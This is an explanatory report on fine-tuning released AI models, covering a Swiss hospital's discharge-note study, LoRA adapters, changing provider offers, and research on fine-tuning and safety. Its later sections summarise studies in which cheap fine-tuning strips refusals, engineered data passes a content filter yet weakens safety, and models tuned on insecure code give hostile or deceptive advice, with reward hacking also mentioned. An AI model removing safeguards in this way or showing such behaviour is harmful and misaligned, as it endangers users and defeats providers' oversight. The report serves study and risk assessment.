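# Fine-tuning of released AI models by their acquirers: whether developers should allow it, and who is responsible for safety afterwards

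## What does it mean to fine-tune a released model, and who is involved?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. It changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The company that builds a model fine-tunes it before release. An organisation that obtains the finished model may then train it again on its own data to suit a particular job.

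The Cantonal Hospital Aarau, a 500-bed hospital in Switzerland, fine-tuned a model to write discharge notes, which summarise a hospital stay for whoever treats the patient next (Burn, Zwick and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*). The hospital started with Mixtral 8×7B, a general model that the French company Mistral AI had put online for anyone to download. It trained a separate version for each of three kinds of case, using 1,028 of its own past notes on planned chemotherapy, 1,920 on acute coronary syndrome and 1,494 on acute back pain. Software first replaced the details that identified patients, and all the work ran on machines inside the hospital, so no records went to an outside company.

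Nine physicians then scored drafts for 30 past cases without knowing which model had written each one. On a scale from 9 to 45, the fine-tuned model received a median of 33. The original Mixtral received 28 when given only instructions and 32 when also given four good notes to imitate. The one-point gap between 33 and 32 is small, particularly as the physicians often disagreed, though automated comparisons with the human-written notes showed a larger advantage for the fine-tuned model. The study was retrospective and did not test the models in routine care, and Burn and colleagues want a clinician to review every note a model drafts.

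Mistral AI is the *provider* here, the organisation that develops a model and releases it by sale, hosted access or download. The hospital is the *acquirer*, which obtains the model and may train it further. Physicians who draft notes with the fine-tuned model would be the acquirer's end users. Patients are third parties, who don't use the model but can still be affected by an error in a note. Burn and colleagues cite earlier research linking poor discharge notes to medication errors and readmissions.

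Most supply chains involve more parties than this. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) also lists the firms that sell data and computing power, the hubs from which people download models, and the stores that distribute finished applications. One organisation can hold several roles. If Aarau passed its tuned model on to other hospitals, it would be both an acquirer of Mistral's model and a provider to those hospitals, at least in the everyday sense, though each law defines these roles differently.

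### Three stages of training

In training, the model makes a prediction, software measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. The stages of training differ mainly in the data, the scale, and who does the work.

*Pretraining* comes first and costs by far the most. Developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model, which has about 117 billion weights, took 2.1 million hours of chip time.

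The provider then refines the base model, partly through *safety training*, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave acceptably. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to reason step by step, use tools, refuse requests such as those for illicit advice, and keep refusing when a user words a prompt to get around those refusals. Some safety work happens earlier. OpenAI had filtered text on hazardous biology out of the pretraining data so that the models would learn less about it.

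Fine-tuning by the acquirer is a third stage. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone training a general model further on a large collection of radiological images. Williams and colleagues cite research that put typical fine-tuning costs below 1% of the cost of the original training. The acquirer uses the same kind of procedure, on the same weights, that the provider used to train the model to refuse certain requests, so fine-tuning can weaken the safety training even when nobody intends it to.

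### Full fine-tuning and adapters

*Full fine-tuning* can change every weight in the model. The acquirer starts with the provider's weights and ends with a complete new set of the same size. According to *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), one copy of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes, so a hundred customised versions would need 35 terabytes.

Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, an *adapter*. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For one such matrix W, the adapted version is

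W′ = W + BA

where A and B are two much thinner matrices. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and the acquirer sets it low. Training adjusts only A and B. Because B starts out filled with zeros, BA is zero too, and training begins from exactly the model that the provider released.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the example of a 4096 by 4096 matrix and a rank of 8. The adapter then has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 entries, about 0.4% of the roughly 16.8 million in the full matrix.

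That percentage measures how many numbers the acquirer trains, not how much of the model changes. The product BA is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix, so adding it to W can alter all 16.8 million entries. The low rank limits how varied the changes can be, because A reduces the 4096 values entering the layer to 8, and B expands those 8 back to 4096. This is enough for many tasks. Hu and colleagues found that adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning on the four families of language model they tested.

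Adapters also reduce how much data an acquirer has to store and pass on. In one GPT-3 configuration, with rank 4 and adapters on only some of the matrices, the adapter file took up 35 megabytes, and a hundred customised versions took up about 354 gigabytes, including the shared original model. An acquirer can keep the adapter as a separate file and swap it for another, or merge it permanently into the weights so that the model runs as fast as before.

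Clinical researchers now use the method routinely. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* describes training small downloadable models to find neck fractures in radiology reports, using rank-8 adapters in every linear layer. Aarau used a variant called QLoRA, which needs less memory because it trains adapters on top of a compressed copy of the model.

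### Examples, preferences and rewards

People who fine-tune a model choose which weights to train and, separately, what to train them on. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, the technical reference for its hosted service, lists three methods.

- **Supervised fine-tuning** uses pairs of an input and a desired output. Aarau's pairs were a patient's diagnoses and history on one side and the physician's actual note on the other, and training made the model more likely to produce that note, word by word.
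- **Preference training** uses two answers to the same input, with a label for the better one. The service offers a version called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. This suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can write down, such as tone.
- **Reinforcement fine-tuning** needs no model answer at all. The model produces its own attempts, a "grader" scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A hospital might score a draft on whether every drug dose in it matches the patient's record.

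When an acquirer fine-tunes a model with rewards, the result depends heavily on the grader. The model learns whatever raises its score, including shortcuts the acquirer did not foresee.

### What fine-tuning is not

Much customisation leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *prompting*, the acquirer writes instructions or examples into the model's input. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes such a system at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. The task was similar to Aarau's, but the system's developers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the clinical notes and structured templates without changing the model. They worked on the templates with 43 patient cases and kept nine for testing.

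*Retrieval* supplies the model with documents when it is used. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan that runs Kimi K2.6, a downloadable Chinese model with about a trillion weights, inside the hospital's closed network. The model searches the hospital's documents itself and works from what it finds. When a guideline changes, staff can replace the document, whereas a model fine-tuned on the old guideline must be trained again.

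Fine-tuning also differs from continual learning in that a fine-tuned model stays the same after training until somebody trains it again. A continually learning product keeps adjusting its weights as it handles cases, so the version in use in March may differ from the one somebody tested in January. *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models* mentions both retraining the fine-tuned model from time to time and developing one capable of "online training" as ways to keep up with changing eye-care guidelines.

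An organisation can also avoid relying on a provider by pretraining its own model. NYU Langone Health in New York did this with Lang1, a family of models pretrained on a mix of its patient records and internet text. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the one-billion-weight version at about $180,000. Even this model predicted outcomes such as readmission or insurance denial at roughly chance level until the team fine-tuned it. Because the hospital had built the model itself, fine-tuning it put no other company's safety work at risk.

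### How a model changes hands

How a provider transfers a model determines what the acquirer can do to it and what the provider can do about it later. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Three arrangements matter for fine-tuning. A *fixed product* is a model that the acquirer can use and prompt but not train. In *hosted fine-tuning*, the acquirer sends data and the provider trains, keeps and runs the changed model. With *downloadable weights*, the acquirer gets a copy of the numbers that make up the model. If anyone can download them, the model is an *open-weight model*.

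| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can see use | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed product | The provider | The provider, within the limits of the contract, and the acquirer | The provider |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The provider, including the changed weights | The provider, which also receives the training data, and the acquirer | The provider |
| Downloadable weights | Everyone who has a copy | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, once copies are in circulation; each holder can only stop using its own |

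The table is simplified in two places. First, some fixed products, such as a scanner with built-in software, run on the acquirer's own equipment, so the acquirer has a locked copy and the provider may see little of its use. Second, in the first two rows, the company running the service may not have developed the model. For example, in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a Microsoft blogger posting as davevoutila (2026) told current customers in February 2026 that they could keep fine-tuning those two OpenAI models, but only on Microsoft's platform.

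The arrangements differ most in whether the developer can withdraw the model. An acquirer that uses hosted fine-tuning has paid for a model it does not hold. OpenAI's list of retirements, *Deprecations*, set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for customers' fine-tuned versions of several older models, including GPT-4. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning to new training jobs in January 2027, and models that customers have already tuned will run only until OpenAI retires the base model. Such shutdowns are inconvenient for a hospital that has built its work around a tuned model, but the power to withdraw a model also lets a provider undo a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found the update excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical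 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not recall.

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it warned in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access. A downloaded model also lacks the filters and monitoring of a hosted service. Acquirers who want those safeguards have to rebuild them, and anyone can choose to run the model without them.

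A provider can put a model's full weights online and also offer fine-tuning on its own service. The American company Thinking Machines did both when it released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Any limit the company sets on its fine-tuning service, Tinker, applies only to customers who choose to train there.

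A provider has to decide before release whether to enable fine-tuning, and it cannot reverse that decision once it publishes the weights. Williams and colleagues speak of "distributed responsibility" for safety after fine-tuning, because neither the provider nor the organisation that fine-tunes the model fully understands it. Mistral AI knows how it trained Mixtral but could hardly have foreseen how several thousand Swiss discharge notes would change it, while the hospital that holds those notes has only partial knowledge of the underlying model.

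## Why do acquirers want to train models further, and which providers let them?

Acquirers fine-tune models mostly because some tasks are easier to demonstrate than to describe. Google Cloud, which sells tuning of Google's Gemini models, gives the examples of chat summaries that replace speakers' names with numbered placeholders and a classifier that answers with only one word. Staff may also have intuitions about good answers that they can't turn into rules. Instead of repeatedly rewording a prompt, they could train the model on a few hundred outputs they already consider right.

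Consistency matters most when other software reads the output. A prompt that usually produces the right format can still fail too often for a system that files thousands of records a day with nobody checking them.

Specialist vocabulary and local knowledge are harder for a provider to supply, because the relevant text is often in an organisation's private files. Mistral AI, for example, could not have trained Mixtral on Aarau's discharge notes. In a 2025 guide for businesses, OpenAI compared a general model to an off-the-rack suit and fine-tuning to having one tailored. It said fine-tuning helps the model learn an industry's terminology and style.

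Some acquirers also serve people whom the provider has little commercial reason to serve well. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists languages with little training text, regional contexts and specialised professional work among the uses that developers of closed models might not prioritise. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), which releases open-weight models and so has a commercial interest in the argument. The argument is still plausible, because a company selling one model worldwide gains little from improving it for a small language community, while a local university or health service may gain a lot.

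Privacy is a reason to fine-tune only when the acquirer can train the model on its own systems. Aarau kept its patient notes in-house, but a hosted service would have required it to send them to an outside company. A hospital that can't share its records therefore needs downloadable weights to fine-tune on them, however good the hosted model is.

### When a tuned model is cheaper

Fine-tuning can also cut running costs, because a tuned model needs fewer instructions and examples in each prompt. The saving depends on what the host charges. For Gemini 3 and later models, running a tuned model costs 1.5 times the base price, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*.

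Suppose a request contains n input tokens, the word fragments that models read and providers bill for. The answer contains m output tokens, each costing k times as much as an input token. If tuning lets the acquirer drop e tokens of instructions and examples from every prompt, the tuned model is cheaper to run when

1.5(n + km) < n + e + km, which simplifies to e > 0.5(n + km).

If a request is 1,000 tokens, the answer is 200, and output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, the acquirer has to cut more than 900 tokens (roughly 700 English words) from the request to save any money, even before counting the cost of training. An acquirer whose prompts are already short would lose money.

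The bigger saving comes from using a smaller model. If a small tuned model does one job as well as a large general one, the acquirer pays the small model's price on every request and usually gets faster answers. The small model does fewer tasks well, but that matters little to a company that only wants to sort support tickets.

### How much fine-tuning adds to a good prompt

Vendors report large gains from fine-tuning. In *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026), a post from Amazon's cloud business AWS, the small Nova Micro model's score rises from 41.4% to about 97% after tuning. But the untuned model is a weak comparison, because an acquirer could also write a better prompt, add examples or buy a stronger model.

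A related problem is that OpenAI's own success stories don't isolate the effect of tuning. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that the company Distyl came first on BIRD-SQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, with a tuned GPT-4o. Its system scored 71.83%, and the runner-up, built on a different, openly available model, scored 70.37%. Distyl's system also reformulated queries and corrected its own work, and the leaderboard doesn't separate the effect of those steps from the effect of tuning.

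The Aarau study is more useful because it tested the untuned model fairly, with four good notes in the prompt. Those notes brought Mixtral's median score to within a point of the fine-tuned version's. Subtracting medians gives only a rough measure of the effect, but it suggests that most of the improvement the physicians noticed was possible without training. The hospital might still prefer the tuned model because it doesn't need four sample notes in every prompt.

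At NYU Langone, by contrast, hospital-trained models predicted readmissions and insurance denials at roughly chance level until Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned them. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. Four notes are enough to show a model what a discharge note looks like, but it needs data from thousands of patients to learn which combinations of diagnoses, drugs and past visits tend to precede a readmission.

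These results are consistent with Google Cloud's advice to its customers to find the best prompt first and tune only if errors keep recurring. It suggests having at least 100 labelled examples, and says their quality matters more than their number. Retrieval works better than tuning when the model lacks a fact that may change, such as a drug guideline.

### OpenAI closes its self-serve service

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI told customers that it was closing self-serve fine-tuning, in which they start training jobs themselves. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access the same day. From 2 July, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days also lost access. Active customers can create new training jobs until 6 January 2027 and can use their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models.

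Fine-tuning ends sooner for some customers. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one customer noted that only o4-mini supported reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI had announced in April, before the closure notice, that it would shut down o4-mini, including tuned versions, on 23 October 2026. It recommends untuned models as replacements, such as GPT-5.5 for customers with a tuned GPT-4.

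OpenAI told developers by email that it was closing self-serve fine-tuning because newer models were much better at following instructions and formats, prompting had become "cheaper and faster", and it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). The passages Sawers quotes don't mention safety. There is no evidence that OpenAI closed the service to avoid screening customers' data and monitoring tuned models, though closing it does spare the company that work.

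The stated reason is believable, and the Aarau scores show how much a few examples in a prompt can achieve. But it is also somewhat circular. The same forum customer wrote that supervised fine-tuning covered only variants of GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. By May 2026 customers had to choose between tuning an old model and prompting a much newer one, and many would have chosen the newer one even if they also wanted to tune it. Falling use of the service is therefore weak evidence about demand for fine-tuning current models. Another participant guessed that OpenAI wanted the chips for other work.

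Developers disagree about how much customers have lost. In a post quoted in Sawers's article, Rinat Abdullin, who founded the AI consultancy BitGN, said that fine-tuning works but is too slow, expensive and risky compared with the alternatives. Laurie Voss of the software company Arize says that a few firms with their own machine-learning teams, such as the maker of the coding tool Cursor, train models more than ever. According to Voss, everyone else now improves the "harness", meaning the prompts, tools and tests around the model.

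*The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) argues that the big laboratories increasingly train their models to work inside the laboratories' own harnesses, which makes the models less general. A customer who builds a different harness may have to counteract behavior learned in the provider's training. Without access to fine-tuning, the customer can only write more instructions.

### What other providers allow

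Some customers can still fine-tune OpenAI's models. Microsoft announced in May 2026 that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 had reached "gated" general availability on its Foundry platform, so customers need approval to use it. Demand for fine-tuning GPT-4o came from few organisations, but they used the tuned models heavily. In the February post that extended GPT-4o training for current customers, davevoutila wrote that there were "hundreds" of them and that they had run trillions of tokens through tuned versions.

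Anthropic has allowed much less. Shankaran, the founder of the software company CallSphere, writes that Anthropic offers no fine-tuning through its own public interface. In 2024, Anthropic opened one small model to tuning through Bedrock, the AWS service that runs models from many developers (*Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*). That route has now closed. AWS bars new fine-tuning jobs once a model enters the "Legacy" stage (*Model lifecycle (Legacy)*). Claude 3 Haiku entered that stage in March 2026 in the one region where customers could tune it, and AWS removed it there in September. Sawers's article, published in May, still listed Claude on Bedrock as an option.

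The same rule has removed most of Bedrock's older options for fine-tuning. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed eight models from other companies: Claude 3 Haiku and seven versions of Meta's Llama. By the start of October, each had become Legacy or was no longer available in the region where customers could tune it. Amazon's own Nova models remained, as did a few open-weight models listed in AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

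Google offers more, but its customers can also lose a tuned model before they can tune a newer one the same way. In April 2026, a customer asked on Google's forum how to replace the tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro model in a working product (*When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*). Google had scheduled that model to shut down on 17 June, and no Gemini 3 model yet supported supervised fine-tuning. By August, Google allowed reinforcement fine-tuning on two smaller Gemini 3 models, but that method needs a scoring system and a different kind of data.

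| Provider | What customers can train | Main limits | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older models, on its own service | Active existing customers only; no new jobs after 6 January 2027 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
| Google | Gemini models, using examples, preferences or rewards | Rewards only for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google Cloud, November 2026; Google Cloud, August 2026 |
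| Anthropic | No Claude model through its own interface | Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock closed to new jobs in March 2026 | Shankaran, 2026; AWS, November 2026 |
| Amazon | Its own Nova models and some open-weight models | No new jobs once a model becomes Legacy | AWS, July 2026; AWS, August 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini; o4-mini and GPT-5 using rewards | GPT-4o models for current customers only; GPT-5 by approval | davevoutila, February 2026; Microsoft, May 2026 |
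| Mistral AI | Downloadable models such as Mixtral 8×7B | The acquirer supplies the machines and expertise | Burn and colleagues, 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling, by download or through its Tinker service | Tinker's rules don't bind those who download | Axios, July 2026 |

Providers change their fine-tuning offers within months, so the dates matter. Most of the strongest closed models are missing from the table, while almost anyone with the hardware can train an open-weight model.

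### Where customers go when a service closes

Customers who lose access to hosted fine-tuning can prompt a newer model instead, as OpenAI recommends. They can also move to another company's tuning service, or train an open-weight model on their own or rented machines.

Cloud companies have made the last option easier. In February 2026 AWS added fine-tuning interfaces compatible with OpenAI's, so customers can move to AWS without rewriting as much software (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models*, 2026). A month later it added twelve open-weight models to SageMaker, another of its services, where customers can train them without managing any machines (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). Eight of the twelve are Qwen models from Alibaba or Qwen-based models from DeepSeek, both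 Chinese companies.

Acquirers can also keep using an open-weight model for as long as they want. AWS plans to remove Mixtral 8×7B from nine of its regions in March 2027, but the Aarau hospital can keep using its tuned version because it has its own copy.

Low prices, good performance and easy customisation are drawing both startups and very large American firms to open-weight models from China, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), an article in the cybersecurity outlet The Record. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees described a broad shift to these models, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, as examples.

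Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps answer about 80,000 messages a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) identifies it as fine-tuned. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one that was embedded in a larger system would take six months.

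These examples show that a company that wants to tune a capable model can already do so without paying a licence fee. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so sales figures can't measure how far the practice has spread. The examples don't show that OpenAI's closure pushed companies towards Chinese models. The committees opened their investigation in April 2026, a month before OpenAI's notice, and price and performance would have attracted customers anyway.

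The chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party worry mainly about where the models come from. They warn in their report that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). One remedy they propose is an American open-weight alternative. This would address dependence on China, but its developer would have just as little control over what acquirers did to the weights.

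### Does closing a service reduce risk or move it?

The effect on safety depends on what customers switch to. Someone who switches from a fine-tuned model to a prompted one keeps the provider's safety training intact and stays under its monitoring, but someone who downloads a model instead may do the same training as before with nobody monitoring it. Tse and colleagues add that a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the acquirers who choose to install it.

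A simple calculation shows which facts would settle the matter. Let p be the average risk from a customer who only prompts a hosted model, h the risk from one who tunes a hosted model, and o the risk from one who tunes a downloaded model. Suppose that p is the lowest and o the highest. If a share f of customers moves to downloaded models when the service closes and the rest go back to prompting, average risk falls only when

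f < (h − p) / (o − p).

If tuning a hosted model adds one unit of risk compared with prompting, and tuning a downloaded model adds three, then closing a hosted tuning service reduces overall risk as long as fewer than a third of its customers switch to downloaded models. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published figures on where its customers went. Which option is riskier can also depend on the type of risk. For leaks of patient data, a model run inside the hospital may be safer than any hosted one.

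Averages also don't show the small number of people who want to cause harm. They can already download a model and remove its safeguards, so closing a hosted model to tuning stops them only if it can do something dangerous that the open ones can't. That gap used to be a strong argument for keeping the best models closed to tuning, but it has narrowed in cybersecurity. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. It puts the cost of stripping the Chinese model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars in computing.

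Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Zhipu, argue that tuning and running the largest open-weight models takes enough computing power and skill to keep most of the danger with well-resourced actors. This can be true even if tuning costs only a few thousand dollars, which is little for a criminal group, because running a very large model afterwards still takes expensive hardware. Neither expense would stop a company like Airbnb. For ordinary acquirers, closing off fine-tuning therefore does the most good where a prompt is nearly as useful as a tuned model, because those customers have little reason to leave. Where tuning is indispensable, as it was for predicting readmissions at NYU, closing it off is more likely to push customers towards weights that no provider oversees.

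## Does fine-tuning weaken the model's safety training?

Fine-tuning often weakens a model's safety training, and how much depends largely on the data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. They then gave it 330 instructions of kinds that OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 rate each reply for harm from 1 to 5. The share of replies rated 5, the most harmful, rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50%.

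Qi and colleagues also found that tuning on ordinary data weakens safety training, which matters more to an ordinary acquirer. They tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 16.1%, and Dolly raised them slightly less. (GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting rate differs from the 1.8% above because the tests used different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.) Neither collection was meant to make a model misbehave, so an acquirer could weaken a model's safety training in the same way without knowing it.

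### Ordinary, harmless data

Later experiments with harmless data have produced anything from a severe loss of safety to an improvement. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found a severe loss. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, small open-weight models that an acquirer could tune on modest hardware, on 14,624 question-and-answer pairs from Alpaca or Dolly. They repeated every run five times with different random seeds and tested the tuned models on 440 unsafe requests. The harmful-compliance rate, the share of these requests that a model carries out instead of refusing, rose substantially in every case. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

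Fraser and colleagues then tested whether the new data or the training procedure had weakened the model's safety. They kept the same questions but trained the Llama model on its own answers, and its safety fell far less. The questions were general ones that the model could already handle, so the loss seems to come from training it on answers that differ from its own in content or style.

A year later, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), at the same institute, the National Research Council Canada, got a milder result. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, they argued that earlier researchers had chosen training settings almost arbitrarily, whereas a real acquirer would try several and keep the version that did the job best. They did this with four models, on tasks with checkable answers. They sent each model 1,840 harmful prompts and counted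 the harmful replies using Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Harmful replies before tuning | After tuning on school maths | After tuning on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% |

Most of these changes are small, and Qwen3-4B, which started out much less safe than the others, improved a great deal. Tuning also raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the maths problems from 46% to 68%. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the data and recovered in later ones. An acquirer who stops after one pass to save money could end up with a less safe model than one who trains for longer.

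The two Canadian studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Fraser and colleagues counted any reply that carried out the request, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted replies with harmful content. A model can stop refusing requests without producing harmful replies. When Fraser and colleagues scored replies to hate-speech requests for toxicity, they found that the tuned Mistral had become clearly more toxic, but the tuned Llama had changed much less, even though it refused less often.

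The amount and choice of data matter too. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues tuned three small Llama and Qwen models on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. The models' harm scores on AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, stayed between 1.00 and 1.13, where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit help. The team engineered a second dataset to weaken refusals. Llama Guard flagged nothing in it, but tuning on it raised the scores to between 2.08 and 2.82.

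An acquirer is unlikely to assemble data like that by accident, but the result means that a dataset can pass a check for harmful content and still weaken a model's safety training. The damage is also hard to notice in normal use. After training on the engineered data, the larger Llama model refused 3.5% of ordinary requests, compared with 3.0% before.

The largest rise in harmful replies after tuning on harmless data comes from models that accept spoken input, and it too depends on how the data is selected. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) tuned three such models on harmless spoken questions and answers. Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful replies rose from 4.6% to 87.1% when they trained it on the quarter of one dataset closest in meaning to harmful requests, but only to 5.4% when they trained it on a random quarter. Random data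 sometimes raised the rate much further. A random three-quarters of the same dataset took Kimi-Audio to 32.7%, and a random half took another model, Qwen2.5-Omni, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

The 87% figure is therefore close to a worst case, but it is still relevant to acquirers whose legitimate work resembles harmful requests, such as a poisons helpline or a bank's fraud team. Their data could be much closer to the selected quarter than to the random one, although none of these studies tested such an organisation's records.

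### Narrow data with a hidden flaw

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security holes, and the model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. It differs from a loss of refusals because the user doesn't have to ask for anything harmful.

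The model tuned on insecure code became misaligned, but a control model tuned on secure code did not, so training on code was not enough by itself to cause the effect. The size of the effect is less certain. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20% misalignment rate comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is still high for a model that nobody had trained to give hostile advice.

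Training data other than code can also trigger this effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes later work that extended it to bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) adds reward hacking, in which a model learns unforeseen shortcuts from a badly designed grader. Few companies would knowingly train a model on bad medical advice, but many have old code or support transcripts that are full of mistakes and that nobody has checked.

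Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models separately on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each. The models had between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. They tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences that did not invite a harmful ending. One sentence began with a betrayal by someone trusted. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship when tuned on secure code and about hunting the person down with a gun when tuned on insecure code.

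A model counted as misaligned only if its insecure version did significantly worse than its secure one. This comparison excludes the general loss that any fine-tuning can cause. Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met the test with both seeds, and both have more than 200 billion weights. Three more met it with one seed. Across all the models, larger ones tended to show a larger effect (a correlation of 0.67).

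Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size in November 2026. They tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 flawed datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on prompts outside the subject of the training data. If a model shows a behaviour at rate *r* before tuning and *r′* afterwards, their measure of the shift is

Δ = (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

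A Δ of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the behaviour became as common as it could be. For example, a rise from 20% to 60% is half of the possible increase, so Δ is 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models tuned on the same prompts with good answers barely changed, which again suggests that the flawed answers caused the shift. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect a loss of ability, because its scores on general tests also fell by almost seven percentage points.

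In this study, the models tuned on insecure code, the original trigger, scored zero on average on the eight questions that made the phenomenon famous. They had still changed in other ways, with a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. An acquirer who used only those eight questions would have missed these changes.

Other work suggests the effect is fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely an artefact of differences in response length. With the lengths evened out, models could go back and forth between aligned and misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models that found misalignment in well under 1% of answers. Emergent misalignment is real, but it is not the usual result when a company fine-tunes a model on imperfect data.

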